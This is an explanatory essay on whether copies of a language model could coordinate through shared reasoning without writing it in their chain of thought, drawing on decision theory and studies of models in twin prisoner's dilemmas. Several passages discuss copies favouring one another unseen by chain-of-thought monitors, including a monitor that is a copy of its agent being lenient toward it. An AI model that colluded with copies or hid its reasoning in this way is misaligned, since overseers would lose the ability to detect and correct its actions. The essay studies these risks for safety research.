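# Would AI copies have to write down their reasoning to coordinate? Latent reasoning, self-knowledge and chain-of-thought monitoring

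## What does it mean for a model to reason about its copies, and where could that reasoning happen?

In copy reasoning, an AI language model decides what to do partly by considering that other running copies of it will probably decide the same way. Copies that reason this way could settle on matching or mutually helpful actions without exchanging a message, which is known as copy coordination. The subject joins two literatures that were largely separate until recently. Philosophers have argued for half a century about how a person should choose when the other party is a near-duplicate of herself. AI safety researchers have come to rely on reading the text that models write while they work, hoping to notice a bad plan before a model carries it out. Must a model write out its reasoning about its copies, or could all of that reasoning take place inside the network, where no one reading the text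 would find it?

### Copies

A large language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which developers set in training and normally don't change afterwards. To serve its customers, a company loads the same weights onto many machines and runs them on many inputs at once. Each run is an instance, and any two instances of one model are copies of each other. Each copy receives only its own prompt, meaning its instructions, documents and earlier conversation. Information passes between instances only if somebody builds a channel between them, such as a shared file or a chat.

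Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates a figure of about 7 million digital workers. It divides the number of tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) that AI systems process in a day by the number a human worker gets through while reading, thinking and writing. The figure measures work done, not the number of instances, but it gives an idea of the scale.

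Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that AI agents in the same negotiation or market often run on the same model, partly because users all want one of the few most capable models. Exact duplicates are rarer because they also need the same quantization (the numerical precision of the weights), surrounding software and instructions. Here, "copy" means a model with the same weights, whether or not it has the same prompt, so how closely two copies' decisions agree can vary.

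### One token at a time

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which are neural networks built as a stack of layers. The network turns each input token into a list of numbers. Each layer then revises the list at every position, using what the layer below computed for that position and the ones before it. These intermediate numbers are called activations. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, so two copies with identical prompts can write different things. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. The software adds that token to the text and starts the next pass.

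Within a forward pass, information only moves from lower layers to higher ones. If a network has computed an intermediate result by layer 40, and the next step needs a computation done in layer 5, the result can't go back down. Later passes can read the layer 40 activations, but only from layers above 40. If the model writes the result as a token, the next pass takes it in at the first layer and every layer can use it. People do something similar when they write down the carried digits in long multiplication. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes written tokens as the model's working memory and concludes that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point. Researchers have to measure how long that series must be.

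A model's chain of thought (CoT) is the text it writes as working before it answers or acts. Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, calls it a scratch pad on which the model passes notes to itself. At first users got this text by asking for it. Developers now train "reasoning models" to produce it at length through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so training pushes the chain of thought to be useful but does not directly push it to look good. Korbak and colleagues argue that it may therefore contain things a polished answer would leave out, such as an intention to cheat. Latent reasoning is computation that stays in the activations and never becomes text.

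A CoT monitor is an automated system that reads the chain of thought, along with other relevant information, and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or pass the case to a person. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor is commonly a language model itself. It may read the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines the wider term, monitorability, as the degree to which an observer can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

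All this describes the standard transformer, and designs are changing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press accounts that the company's Astra model uses one such technique, "recurrent depth". A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing a token, which gives it more steps of computation before it writes anything.

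### Two calculators and a twin

One copy's decision can be evidence about another's because both run the same computation. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other also shows 7336. The calculators agree because they compute the same function on the same input, which has only one right output, even though neither affects the other. The inference is strong but not certain, since a stray cosmic ray could corrupt one of them.

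This is logical correlation, a dependence between two decisions that come from the same decision procedure, though neither causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "subjunctive dependence" and contrast it with coincidence. If both calculators happen to be pink, the second would still have been pink had the owner of the first bought a green one. Two copies of a language model resemble the calculators, with the weights as the function and the prompt as the sum. The likeness is imperfect because prompts differ and the choice of tokens is partly random.

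The standard test case is the twin prisoner's dilemma. An agent and her twin, who cannot communicate, each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns a little more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn far more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each cares only about her own winnings, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations.

Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes. Nothing the agent does in her room can affect what happens in the other, so she takes her twin's choice as fixed, sees that defecting is better for her either way, and defects. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, held that this is true "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", even if they are certain to decide alike. He agreed that people who cooperate with like-minded partners can justifiably expect cooperation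 in return, but denied that this is a reason to cooperate, since the partner would have done the same thing regardless. Many decision theorists side with him. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) acknowledges this, then considers the choice facing someone who programs an agent to play against a perfect copy of itself. Giving the agent the causal rule would be a mistake, because both copies would defect and do worse than if both had cooperated.

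Evidential decision theory judges an act by the outcome one should expect given that one does it. An agent's twin almost certainly makes the same choice she does, and mutual cooperation is better for her than mutual defection, so she cooperates. Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality" also leads to cooperation, because each player chooses as if all similar reasoners will reach her own conclusion. The usual objection to evidential decision theory is that it gives weight to the wrong kind of correlation. In an example Yudkowsky and Soares retell, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An evidential reasoner gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, though quitting does nothing for her health. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's own theory, an agent asks which output of the shared decision procedure would turn out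 best, so she cooperates with her twin and keeps smoking.

Researchers can study language models without settling this dispute, but it matters which pattern a given model follows, because a causal reasoner won't act differently because a copy is present. Two causal reasoners with the same weights will still tend to match, since both defect, so copies can make the same choice without reasoning about each other.

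### Having a fact, using it and saying so

Discussions of self-knowledge in models often treat three different things as one. A model *has* a fact about itself, such as that many copies of it are running at once, if it states the fact correctly when asked. It *uses* the fact if the fact changes what it chooses. It *verbalizes* the use if it writes in its chain of thought that the fact was a reason for the choice.

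These can easily occur separately. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and gave each a score for how similar it was to the other player. Six of them always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini had the same information in its prompt but defected at every score. It tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker, as in causal decision theory. A model's choices can also depend on a fact that it would fail to report if asked, and its chain of thought can discuss copies at length when it would have made the same choice anyway.

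Each case needs different evidence. A researcher can learn whether a model has a fact by asking it, and whether it verbalizes the fact by reading what it wrote. Whether the model uses the fact is harder to establish, because that is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. The researcher has to change the fact, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model's choice changes.

Suppose two instances of a coding model are running tests for different customers on the same server. Each can use all the processors or leave half of them free. Using them all helps an instance's own job whatever the other does, but if both do so, the jobs interfere with each other and both finish late. Both instances leave half free. This could have happened in at least three ways.

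- The chain of thought contains the argument. The other job is running the same model, that model will probably settle the question the same way, and so it is better to leave room.
- The chain of thought is about the tests and nothing else. The fact that the other job belongs to a copy was nonetheless represented in the activations, and it tipped the choice. Had the other job belonged to a different company's model, this instance would have taken everything.
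- There was no such inference, written or unwritten. Training left the model with a habit of not hogging machines, both instances have the habit, and each would have left half free for anybody.

The first transcript gives a monitor some evidence. The other two could be identical word for word, even though one reflects a general habit of sharing and the other a disposition to favour one's copies. A developer can find the habit by ordinary testing, because it is visible in the model's dealings with everyone. The disposition shows only when the other party is a copy, and it could affect more than the sharing of processors. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically set one frontier AI agent to monitor another. If both run the same model, the monitor is a copy of the agent it monitors, and being lenient with each other could be the cooperative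 choice.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to think out loud, because it cannot do them otherwise, from tasks on which it merely tends to. This distinction matters for interpreting a transcript that never mentions copies. If reasoning about copies takes more steps than a model can manage in its activations, such a transcript is good evidence that the reasoning did not occur, provided the text is legible and the model has not disguised the reasoning. If the reasoning fits inside a forward pass, the same transcript is compatible with both the second and third stories about the server.

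## What steps lead from "they are copies of me" to a decision?

A model that knows it is dealing with copies of itself still has to take several steps to reach a decision, though not necessarily in words.

1. Recognise that the other agents are copies. This takes facts about oneself: which model one is, and whether they are the same one.
2. Judge whether the copies' inputs match in the respects that matter. This takes facts about one's own prompt and a guess at theirs.
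3. Infer how likely the copies are to choose alike. This takes some knowledge of how one reasons and how much one's answers vary from run to run.
4. Compare the options in light of that likelihood, which is arithmetic.
5. Where several joint plans are equally good, pick the one that copies would also pick. This takes a sense of what stands out to a mind like one's own.
6. Act on the result.

Causal and evidential reasoners can agree about how alike the copies are, and part ways only when they compare the options.

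### The arithmetic

In the example of two instances on a shared server, suppose that when one instance leaves half the processors free, it loses 1 point and the other gains 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which leaving processors free is cooperating. In each cell of the table, the first number is the score of the instance choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
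| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Under the evidential rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives in general form, a player weights each payoff by the probability of the other player's choice given their own. In this game, cooperating lowers a copy's own payoff by 1 for certain, and the only reason to do it is that it may be evidence that the other copy will cooperate, which would add 2. So cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the other copy is more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate when the first copy cooperates than when it defects.

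A model will seldom have both of those probabilities. More often it will have a single figure for how alike the copies are, and must then assume what a copy does when it doesn't match.

Suppose a non-matching copy does the opposite, and call the probability of a match m. Cooperating is then worth m × 1 + (1 − m) × (−1), or 2m − 1. Defecting is worth m × 0 + (1 − m) × 2, or 2 − 2m. Cooperating is better when m exceeds 3/4.

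Alternatively, a non-matching copy might do whatever it would have done anyway, which is its baseline. Let b be the probability that the other copy matches one's choice. If the baseline is defection, cooperating is worth b × 1 + (1 − b) × (−1), or 2b − 1, and defecting is worth 0, so cooperating is better when b exceeds 1/2. If the baseline is cooperation, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2 − 2b, so the threshold is again 1/2. Kundu and colleagues found that models more often assume a baseline of defection than assume that a non-matching copy makes the opposite choice.

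The two thresholds for how alike copies must be describe the same strength of dependence in different units. A copy that follows one's lead half the time and otherwise defects will match every defection and half of one's acts of cooperation, which averages to 3/4. Lewis measured the reliability of a replica by this kind of average. The better choice for a model whose prompt describes the other copy as "60% similar" therefore depends on what the figure measures. Cooperating is better if it is the chance that the other copy follows one's lead, but defecting is better if it is the overall chance that the two choices match.

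The payoffs matter as much as the similarity. If leaving room gave the other instance 5 points instead of 2, a similarity of 1/5 would be enough. In Lewis's version, each player can turn down a thousand dollars so that the other receives a million. An average match rate just above 0.5005 is enough in that case, so even a very poor replica is good enough.

### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues turned the baseline assumption into a general definition. A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone. A player in a *similarity equilibrium* who considers changing expects company: each other player makes the same change with probability b and otherwise stays put. For two players in a symmetric game, both using strategy s, the condition is that for every alternative s′

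u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s),

where u is a player's expected payoff and her own strategy comes first in the brackets.

At b = 0 nobody follows, so the condition is the same as for a Nash equilibrium. At b = 1 everybody follows, so a strategy meets the condition only if the players would not do better by all using a different one, which makes it the best symmetric profile. In the server game, mutual defection is the only similarity equilibrium when b is below 1/2, and mutual cooperation is the only one when b is above 1/2.

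Real copies will mostly fall short of b = 1, but Kundu and colleagues proved that a small shortfall does limited harm. In a two-player game, any similarity equilibrium falls short of the best symmetric outcome by at most (1 − b) times the full range of payoffs. For intermediate values of b, however, there may be no equilibrium. They constructed a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which some change always looks worth making, whatever both players are doing, so copies that followed the rule would have no stable answer to converge on.

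The definition takes b as given, so a model needs a way to estimate it. One source is past play. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that infer similarity from earlier interactions. Another approach is to treat b as uncertainty about whether the other player uses the same decision procedure. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), the players' choices are correlated if it does and independent if it does not.

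Treutlein also uses a broader solution concept, Wolfgang Spohn's "dependency equilibrium". The players hold a joint belief about what everyone will do, and each player's action has to be the best one given what it implies about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies. But Treutlein proves that if the players' actions are independent, only Nash equilibria remain. So if the randomness in a language model's output made its copies' actions independent, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would no longer be an equilibrium for them.

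### Why sampling does not destroy the correlation

Suppose that two copies with identical prompts each cooperate with the same probability q and that their random draws are independent. Both cooperate with probability q², an instance cooperates alone with probability q(1 − q), and it defects alone with the same probability. Its expected payoff is

q² × 1 + q(1 − q) × (−1) + q(1 − q) × 2 + (1 − q)² × 0 = q.

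Each copy's expected payoff is exactly q, so each does best when q is 1. The copies draw their choices independently, but they share the same q because it comes from the weights and the prompt. When a copy reasons its way to a higher q, it should expect that the other has too.

An agent that already knew q would learn nothing about the other copy from its own draw, and Treutlein's result would apply. But an agent still making up its mind doesn't know q. Suppose it thinks q is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. If it finds itself cooperating, 0.9 becomes more likely, and the probability that the other copy cooperates is 0.82. If it finds itself defecting, that probability is 0.18. The difference is 64 percentage points, more than the 50 required in the server game.

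### When several plans are equally good

In the server game, one joint plan is best for both copies. Often, though, several plans are equally good, as when two copies have to save their results under the same file name without having agreed on one. Any name works if both choose it. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, point out that players can't use payoffs to choose between such options, so they have to rely on the labels. Copies of a deterministic algorithm always succeed if they get the same input, because they give the same answer. Copies that sample their answers, or whose prompts differ, need an option that stands out, which game theorists call a Schelling point.

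Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 language models and 301 people twelve open-ended requests, such as naming a city or a positive number. When the aim was to match another player of the same kind, two instances of the same model agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. Much of the models' agreement comes from the similarity between instances, which also agreed 58% of the time when they had no reason to match. But the models also adjusted to the task, answering "1" 5.8% of the time when they just had to name a number and 78.8% of the time when they had to match. The results were similar whether the prompt described the other player as an identical copy or as another person, so models can manage this step without first recognising a copy.

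The same similarity makes it harder for copies to coordinate when they need to do different things. Identical deterministic copies with identical inputs always make the same choice. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, instances that were supposed to give different answers still gave the same one 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* adapts a harder case from Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, and if exactly five of them reply, those five get a billion dollars each. Perfectly similar players do best by each replying with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 20% of the time. Now suppose each letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back. If all twenty settle on the rule "reply if your number is 1 to 5" before turning the letter over, they always succeed. Copies can use a difference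 between their prompts in the same way if they share the rule for interpreting it.

### Different prompts and different roles

One objection to copy reasoning is that real copies rarely get the same input. Oesterheld replies that many differences are harmless. If one player reads the instructions in Times New Roman and another in Arial, or one has forgotten some childhood memory, their choices remain strongly correlated as long as the differences don't affect the reasoning. Language models may be more sensitive to small differences. Some of the models Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated far less when the prompt presented the same score as a measure of difference rather than similarity.

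Other differences do affect the reasoning, especially differences in what the copies know. Oesterheld's principle is that acting for some reason gives an agent no evidence about others who don't know or care about that reason. If only one of the two server instances can see that the other job runs on the same model, it may conclude that copies should leave room for each other, but the other instance can't draw that conclusion. The informed instance therefore needs evidence that the other also knows it faces a copy, in addition to knowing that they share weights.

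Knowing what the others have chosen can also defeat the inference. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a player is about to post her decision to cooperate when a postal worker, whose predictions have almost always been right, tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own choice now adds almost nothing to what she knows about theirs, so she no longer has a reason to cooperate. If the postal worker tells everyone something similar, everyone defects, and the information leaves them all worse off. Oesterheld's remedy is to commit to cooperating before hearing the prediction. A copy that can read a log of what earlier copies did is in much the same position as that player.

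Copies may also have different roles. If one copy is buying and another is selling, the buyer should not expect all copies to settle on favouring buyers. Oesterheld illustrates this with a player named Dennis who adopts the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Each of the other players has a matching reason to favour herself, not Dennis, so he should expect them to invent exceptions of their own. Copies in different roles can instead share a rule that assigns an action to every role. Treutlein represents this by giving each player a type, which covers both its values and its circumstances, and by letting a strategy specify what every type does. Such a rule can be easier to accept when a copy is uncertain about its own role. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, note that an agent among copies may not know which copy it is, and that this can help cooperation.

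### Does the correlation reach beyond near-exact copies?

Oesterheld thinks this reasoning extends beyond exact duplicates, because agents with very different values and histories can still use the same method of making decisions. But he concedes that nobody has a precise account of how to measure the correlations between such agents' decisions, and he thinks these correlations are usually too weak to matter between people on Earth. If he received one of Hofstadter's letters, he would not assume that the others would almost certainly choose as he did.

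His argument for cooperating anyway depends on the number of players. In a game he adapts from Hofstadter, each of 20 players either gives every other player $2 or takes $5 for herself. A player can expect more money from giving if it raises the probability that each of the other 19 gives by more than about 13 percentage points, because 19 × $2 × 0.13 is roughly $5. With more players, a smaller increase is enough. A model with thousands of copies could therefore have an evidential reason to cooperate with them even if prompts and sampling had weakened the correlation between any two, as long as each could benefit from what the others do.

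Oesterheld finds that negative correlation, where one agent tends to do the opposite of another, can't be widespread. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. Copies of a language model share their weights, so they are a more favourable case for positive correlation than human strangers.

### The causal theorist's denial

The deepest objection comes from Lewis, who denied that correlation, however strong, is a reason to cooperate. He argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a player gets a closed box and may also take a visible thousand dollars. The box contains a million if a predictor expected her to leave the thousand. One way to predict her choice is to put a replica of her in the same situation and see what it does. A fellow prisoner is such a replica, though usually a poor one. Her choice doesn't affect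 whether the million is in the box, so Lewis would take the thousand, and for the same reason he would defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the calculation above, the causal theorist replaces the probability that the other copy cooperates *given that* this one does with the probability that it *would* cooperate *if* this one did. Neither copy can affect the other, so the second probability is the same whatever this copy chooses. Cooperating therefore lowers this copy's payoff by 1 and brings no return, for every value of b. Kundu and colleagues accept that a causal theorist will reject their equilibrium, and offer it mainly as a description of how models behave.

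One reply is that even causal reasoners should want to become cooperators if they can do so before they are copied. Oesterheld imagines an agent who learns that someone will copy her overnight and have her play against the copies in the morning. If she can bind herself to cooperate before the copying, she causes all the copies to cooperate too, and she profits. Once the copies exist, binding herself no longer has this effect. A deployed instance of a language model is already one of the copies, so the argument applies only to whoever trains the weights.

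Another way to answer the objection is to set up the game so that similarity causally affects what the other player does. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), players submit policies that act for them, and each policy can respond to a measure of how different the two policies are. If one player switches to a policy that defects, the policies become less alike, which causes the other policy to defect too. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the simplest case, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if the two programs are identical. Causal theorists can accept these arrangements, but this kind of cooperation requires a trustworthy comparison of the two agents, and copies that merely suspect they face each other don't have one.

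The argument is unsettled. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30% would take both the closed box and the thousand, and about 20% would take only the closed box.

### What a model could learn once and reuse

A model does not have to go through every step each time. In each conversation, it has to work out whether a particular agent is a copy and what that agent can see, because those facts change. Its weights could store which model it is, or its prompt could state it. Its sense of which options stand out comes from training.

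Training could also replace the comparison of options with a ready-made rule, such as "with copies, do what you would want every copy to do". The model could apply this rule without having followed the argument for it. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite several learning methods that produce agents that behave like evidential reasoners. They also cite work showing that softmax Q-learning, a common method, tends to produce behaviour closer to that of causal reasoners. In Q-learning, an agent estimates from experience how much reward each action brings, and the softmax version picks actions with higher estimates more often.

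Using a stored rule takes less computation, which could help the remaining steps fit inside a single forward pass, but the rule is less sensitive to the details of the case. Suppose the similarity between the two server instances is 0.8, and the benefit of leaving room drops from 2 points to 1.1. The threshold then rises from 1/2 to about 0.91, which is above 0.8, so an instance that does the arithmetic stops leaving room, but one that relies on the rule continues.

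## What do models write when they are told they face a copy?

Researchers can find out which of these steps a model writes down by telling it that the other player decides much as it does and reading its chain of thought. In nearly all the experiments so far, the prompt states how alike the players are and invites the model to reason before it answers. The transcripts show that models write copy reasoning under those conditions, but not that a model would raise the subject unprompted or that it had to write the argument down to reach its choice.

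### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0. Each payoff is one point higher than in the server game, so the thresholds are the same. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and that the other player saw the same similarity score. They took ten answers from each model at every score from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points.

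When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score, and its cooperation rate rose only slowly as the score increased.

Six models switched from defection to cooperation as the score rose: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell back to 0% at higher scores.

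One of Claude's answers at 100% suggests a reason for the fall. Claude argued that both players reason identically and that defecting is better whatever the other does, so both will defect. On this view, a higher score only makes the other player more certain to defect. But when the prompt said that the score came from a named set of test questions, Claude's cooperation instead rose steadily with the score and was generally high from 60% upwards.

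The models that responded to similarity also responded sensibly to the payoffs. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of the other player's cooperation in two steps, lowering the threshold to 20% and then to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the similarity score reached 10% to 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10 doesn't change the threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' choices. When the prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst without giving numbers, the models supplied numbers in their reasoning, usually the standard ones, and worked from those.

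The models did worse with two other players. In a three-player public goods game, each player keeps a point or puts it into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. The similarity threshold for contributing is still 50%, but DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42% of the time and Claude stopped contributing. Only Gemini contributed at high rates, once the similarity score reached 60%. Kundu and colleagues suggest that a model may be put off because, at 50% similarity to each of the others, there is only a 25% chance that both will make the same choice it does. That shouldn't matter in this game, since each contribution adds to the pool whether or not the others contribute.

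### What the chains of thought contain

Kundu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, check the chains of thought for 17 possible justifications. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model in every setting, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. As the score rose, superrational reasoning appeared in more of the chains of thought, up to 96%. The models also shifted from describing the other player as an independent agent to describing it as a statistically correlated one, and then as a predictable part of their own decision.

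So the models mostly wrote about cooperation as a way to get more points for themselves, with little sign of loyalty to similar agents. The 96% figure needs care because the judge recorded only whether a justification was present, not whether it settled the choice. Whether these chains of thought cause the choices that follow them is a separate problem. The figure also needs care because the judge's definition of superrationality begins with the symmetry between the players, which models that defect cite too.

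In the examples that Kundu and colleagues read by hand, the same premise led to opposite conclusions. At a score of 60%, Gemma cooperated in one answer because it reasoned that the other player had a 60% chance of reaching the same conclusion as Gemma and would otherwise defect. In another, it defected because it reasoned that a player who thinks like it does would also notice that defection dominates. Claude's answers at 80% split in the same way. In the cooperative one, Claude calculated an expected 1.6 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, which assumes that a player who doesn't match does the opposite.

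At a similarity score of 50%, the two options are worth the same. Kimi wrote out this tie, then cooperated in one answer and defected in another. It cooperated because the similarity made mutual cooperation achievable, and defected because defecting has the better worst case and the similarity score might be slightly off.

The first version of the prompt said only "you are X% similar to your opponent", and the models interpreted this in at least three ways: as a general likeness in style or values, as the chance that the two answers are correlated, or as the chance that both players draw their answers from the same distribution. Kundu and colleagues revised the sentence until one interpretation predominated. The final version defines the score as how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem. With this wording, a model mainly has to compare the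 options, without having to recognise a copy, compare its own prompt with the other's, or estimate how often they would agree.

### What changes when a model reasons less

For all the results so far, Kundu and colleagues asked the models to reason in writing and set the reasoning effort to "low" where they could control it. With Gemini only, they compared four levels of effort. At the lowest level, they also changed the prompt to ask for a decision without written reasoning.

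Gemini behaved much the same at all four effort levels. The main difference was that it shifted from defection to cooperation most gradually at low effort and very sharply at high effort. At high effort, it defected below 50%, was indifferent at 50% and cooperated above it, which is exactly the right policy according to the theory.

This result bears most directly on whether AI copies would have to write out their reasoning to coordinate, and it suggests that they wouldn't in this very simple case. More reasoning made Gemini more exact about where to switch, but it didn't need a written argument to cooperate with a player it had been told was similar. However, the experiment tested only one model in one game, and the lowest reasoning level changed both the effort setting and the instructions, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

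Gemini may have learned a simple association between high similarity and cooperation rather than carrying out the whole calculation silently. Two other findings by Kundu and colleagues make this plausible. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt said that a similarity score existed but was not available. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that supposedly measured how well two random sequences of coin tosses or die rolls matched, even though the prompt explained that an outside process had generated the sequences, so the scores were no evidence of how anyone would play. Only DeepSeek and Gemma generally treated these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score reached 100%. Kundu and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

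### Copies and correlated strangers

A model might cooperate with a copy because it expects the copy to make the same decision, or because it favours its own kind. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026), tried to separate these explanations using more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. They found that the apparent effect of self-recognition came from expected correlation. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose decisions were correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy of themselves.

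This agrees with Kundu and colleagues' experiments, where models write about the chance of a match and their own payoffs. It also means that "copy" is a slightly misleading name for what the models respond to, because a model should also cooperate with another company's model if it believes that model would reason the same way.

Za and colleagues also found that model families differed widely. Telling models to be "rational" made some more likely to cooperate and others less likely, perhaps because causal and evidential reasoners both consider their own choice the rational one.

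The prompts in these studies tell the model about the correlation, whereas Meulemans and colleagues left the models to infer it. Their agents saw a record of earlier play, either with the partner itself or with the same scripted opponents the partner had faced, and could use it to work out whether the partner behaved as they did. In social dilemmas where classical game theory predicts mutual defection, agents that planned optimally consistently reached stable cooperation.

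Meulemans and colleagues explain this with a theoretical model called the embedded Bayesian agent. The agent counts itself as part of the world it predicts, and it is uncertain about its own decision-making algorithm. Its decision to cooperate is therefore evidence about any partner that seems to run a similar algorithm, just as it is for a copy that doesn't yet know its own probability of cooperating. Showing agents records of each other's behaviour is closer to deployment than stating a percentage, since agents that work together often have such records. However, the researchers selected these records and showed them to the agents.

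### One chain of thought, step by step

An August 2026 research note, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, includes a complete chain of thought by Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. (RL is reinforcement learning.) Kimi plays one of two vendors at a one-day fair who each decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it, with the same payoffs as in the server game. According to the prompt, the other vendor is another instance of the model, with the same weights, reading the same sheet.

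Kimi starts by listing the payoffs and finds that slashing is better whatever the other vendor does. It uses the fact that the other vendor is a copy only to predict that the copy will reach the same conclusion, so both will slash and earn nothing. It considers whether two identical vendors might both settle on holding as the natural point of agreement, but rejects the idea because nothing would stop the other vendor from slashing.

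Kimi then changes direction and writes that if both vendors are sure to give the same answer, they can only both hold or both slash, and holding is better. It mentions Newcomb's problem and Hofstadter's superrationality, and describes itself as choosing for both vendors at once.

Kimi then goes over the argument several more times. It writes that the other instance might reason from dominance and slash, as Kimi itself might. It repeats that if it is Kimi, the other vendor is Kimi too. It also discusses whether a different random seed could make slashing safer. Each time it returns to holding, which is its final answer.

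Kimi writes down nearly all the steps of copy reasoning here, some of them several times. But the argument that decides its answer takes only a few lines, and the rest is repetition, doubt and checks on the answer format. A long chain of thought is therefore poor evidence that the inference is long. Kimi also comments that the prompt, like many puzzles of this kind, seems meant to push it towards cooperation. Some of its confidence may come from guessing what the puzzle's author wants, which wouldn't help a copy that met the same situation during ordinary work.

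### Why the training rewarded defection

This answer came from the first of 70 training steps. In each step, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 32 prompts. They scored each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15, then trained the model to make answers above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. This is a common way to train reasoning models, and it doesn't require anyone to specify the correct choice.

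With the server game's payoffs, the grades depend on how many of the 16 answers cooperate.

| Answers that cooperate | Grade of a cooperator | Grade of a defector | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 16 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 of 16 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 1 of 16 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The group's average grade equals the share of answers that cooperate, so copies collectively earn more when more of them cooperate. But within any mixed group, a defector's grade is about 1.13 points higher than a cooperator's. Training compares each answer only with others from its own group, so it strengthens defection whenever the group is mixed. Cooperation's only advantage is that cooperative answers tend to come from cooperative groups, and subtracting the group's average removes it. In effect, the grading holds the other copies' choices fixed, as a causal decision theorist would. If all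 16 answers agree, every grade equals the average and training doesn't push either way.

In many of the prompts, a lone defector earned 10 points instead of 2. Defection is a less clear sign of causal reasoning in those games, because even an evidential reasoner would do well to defect some of the time. Two copies that each cooperate with probability q expect 9q − 8q² points, which is highest when q is about 0.56.

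Halfway through the training, Kimi still chose to hold its price at the fair. By the last step, it slashed its price. It still wrote that the other vendor was an identical instance, but now concluded from this only that both would see that slashing dominates. It also wrote that its choice couldn't influence the other vendor's, because they choose at the same time. The training graded only the choices, but the written argument changed too.

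### From games to philosophy

The change carried over to questions outside the games. The researchers asked Kimi which decision theory is correct, 1,000 times before training and 1,000 times after. It was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory after training.

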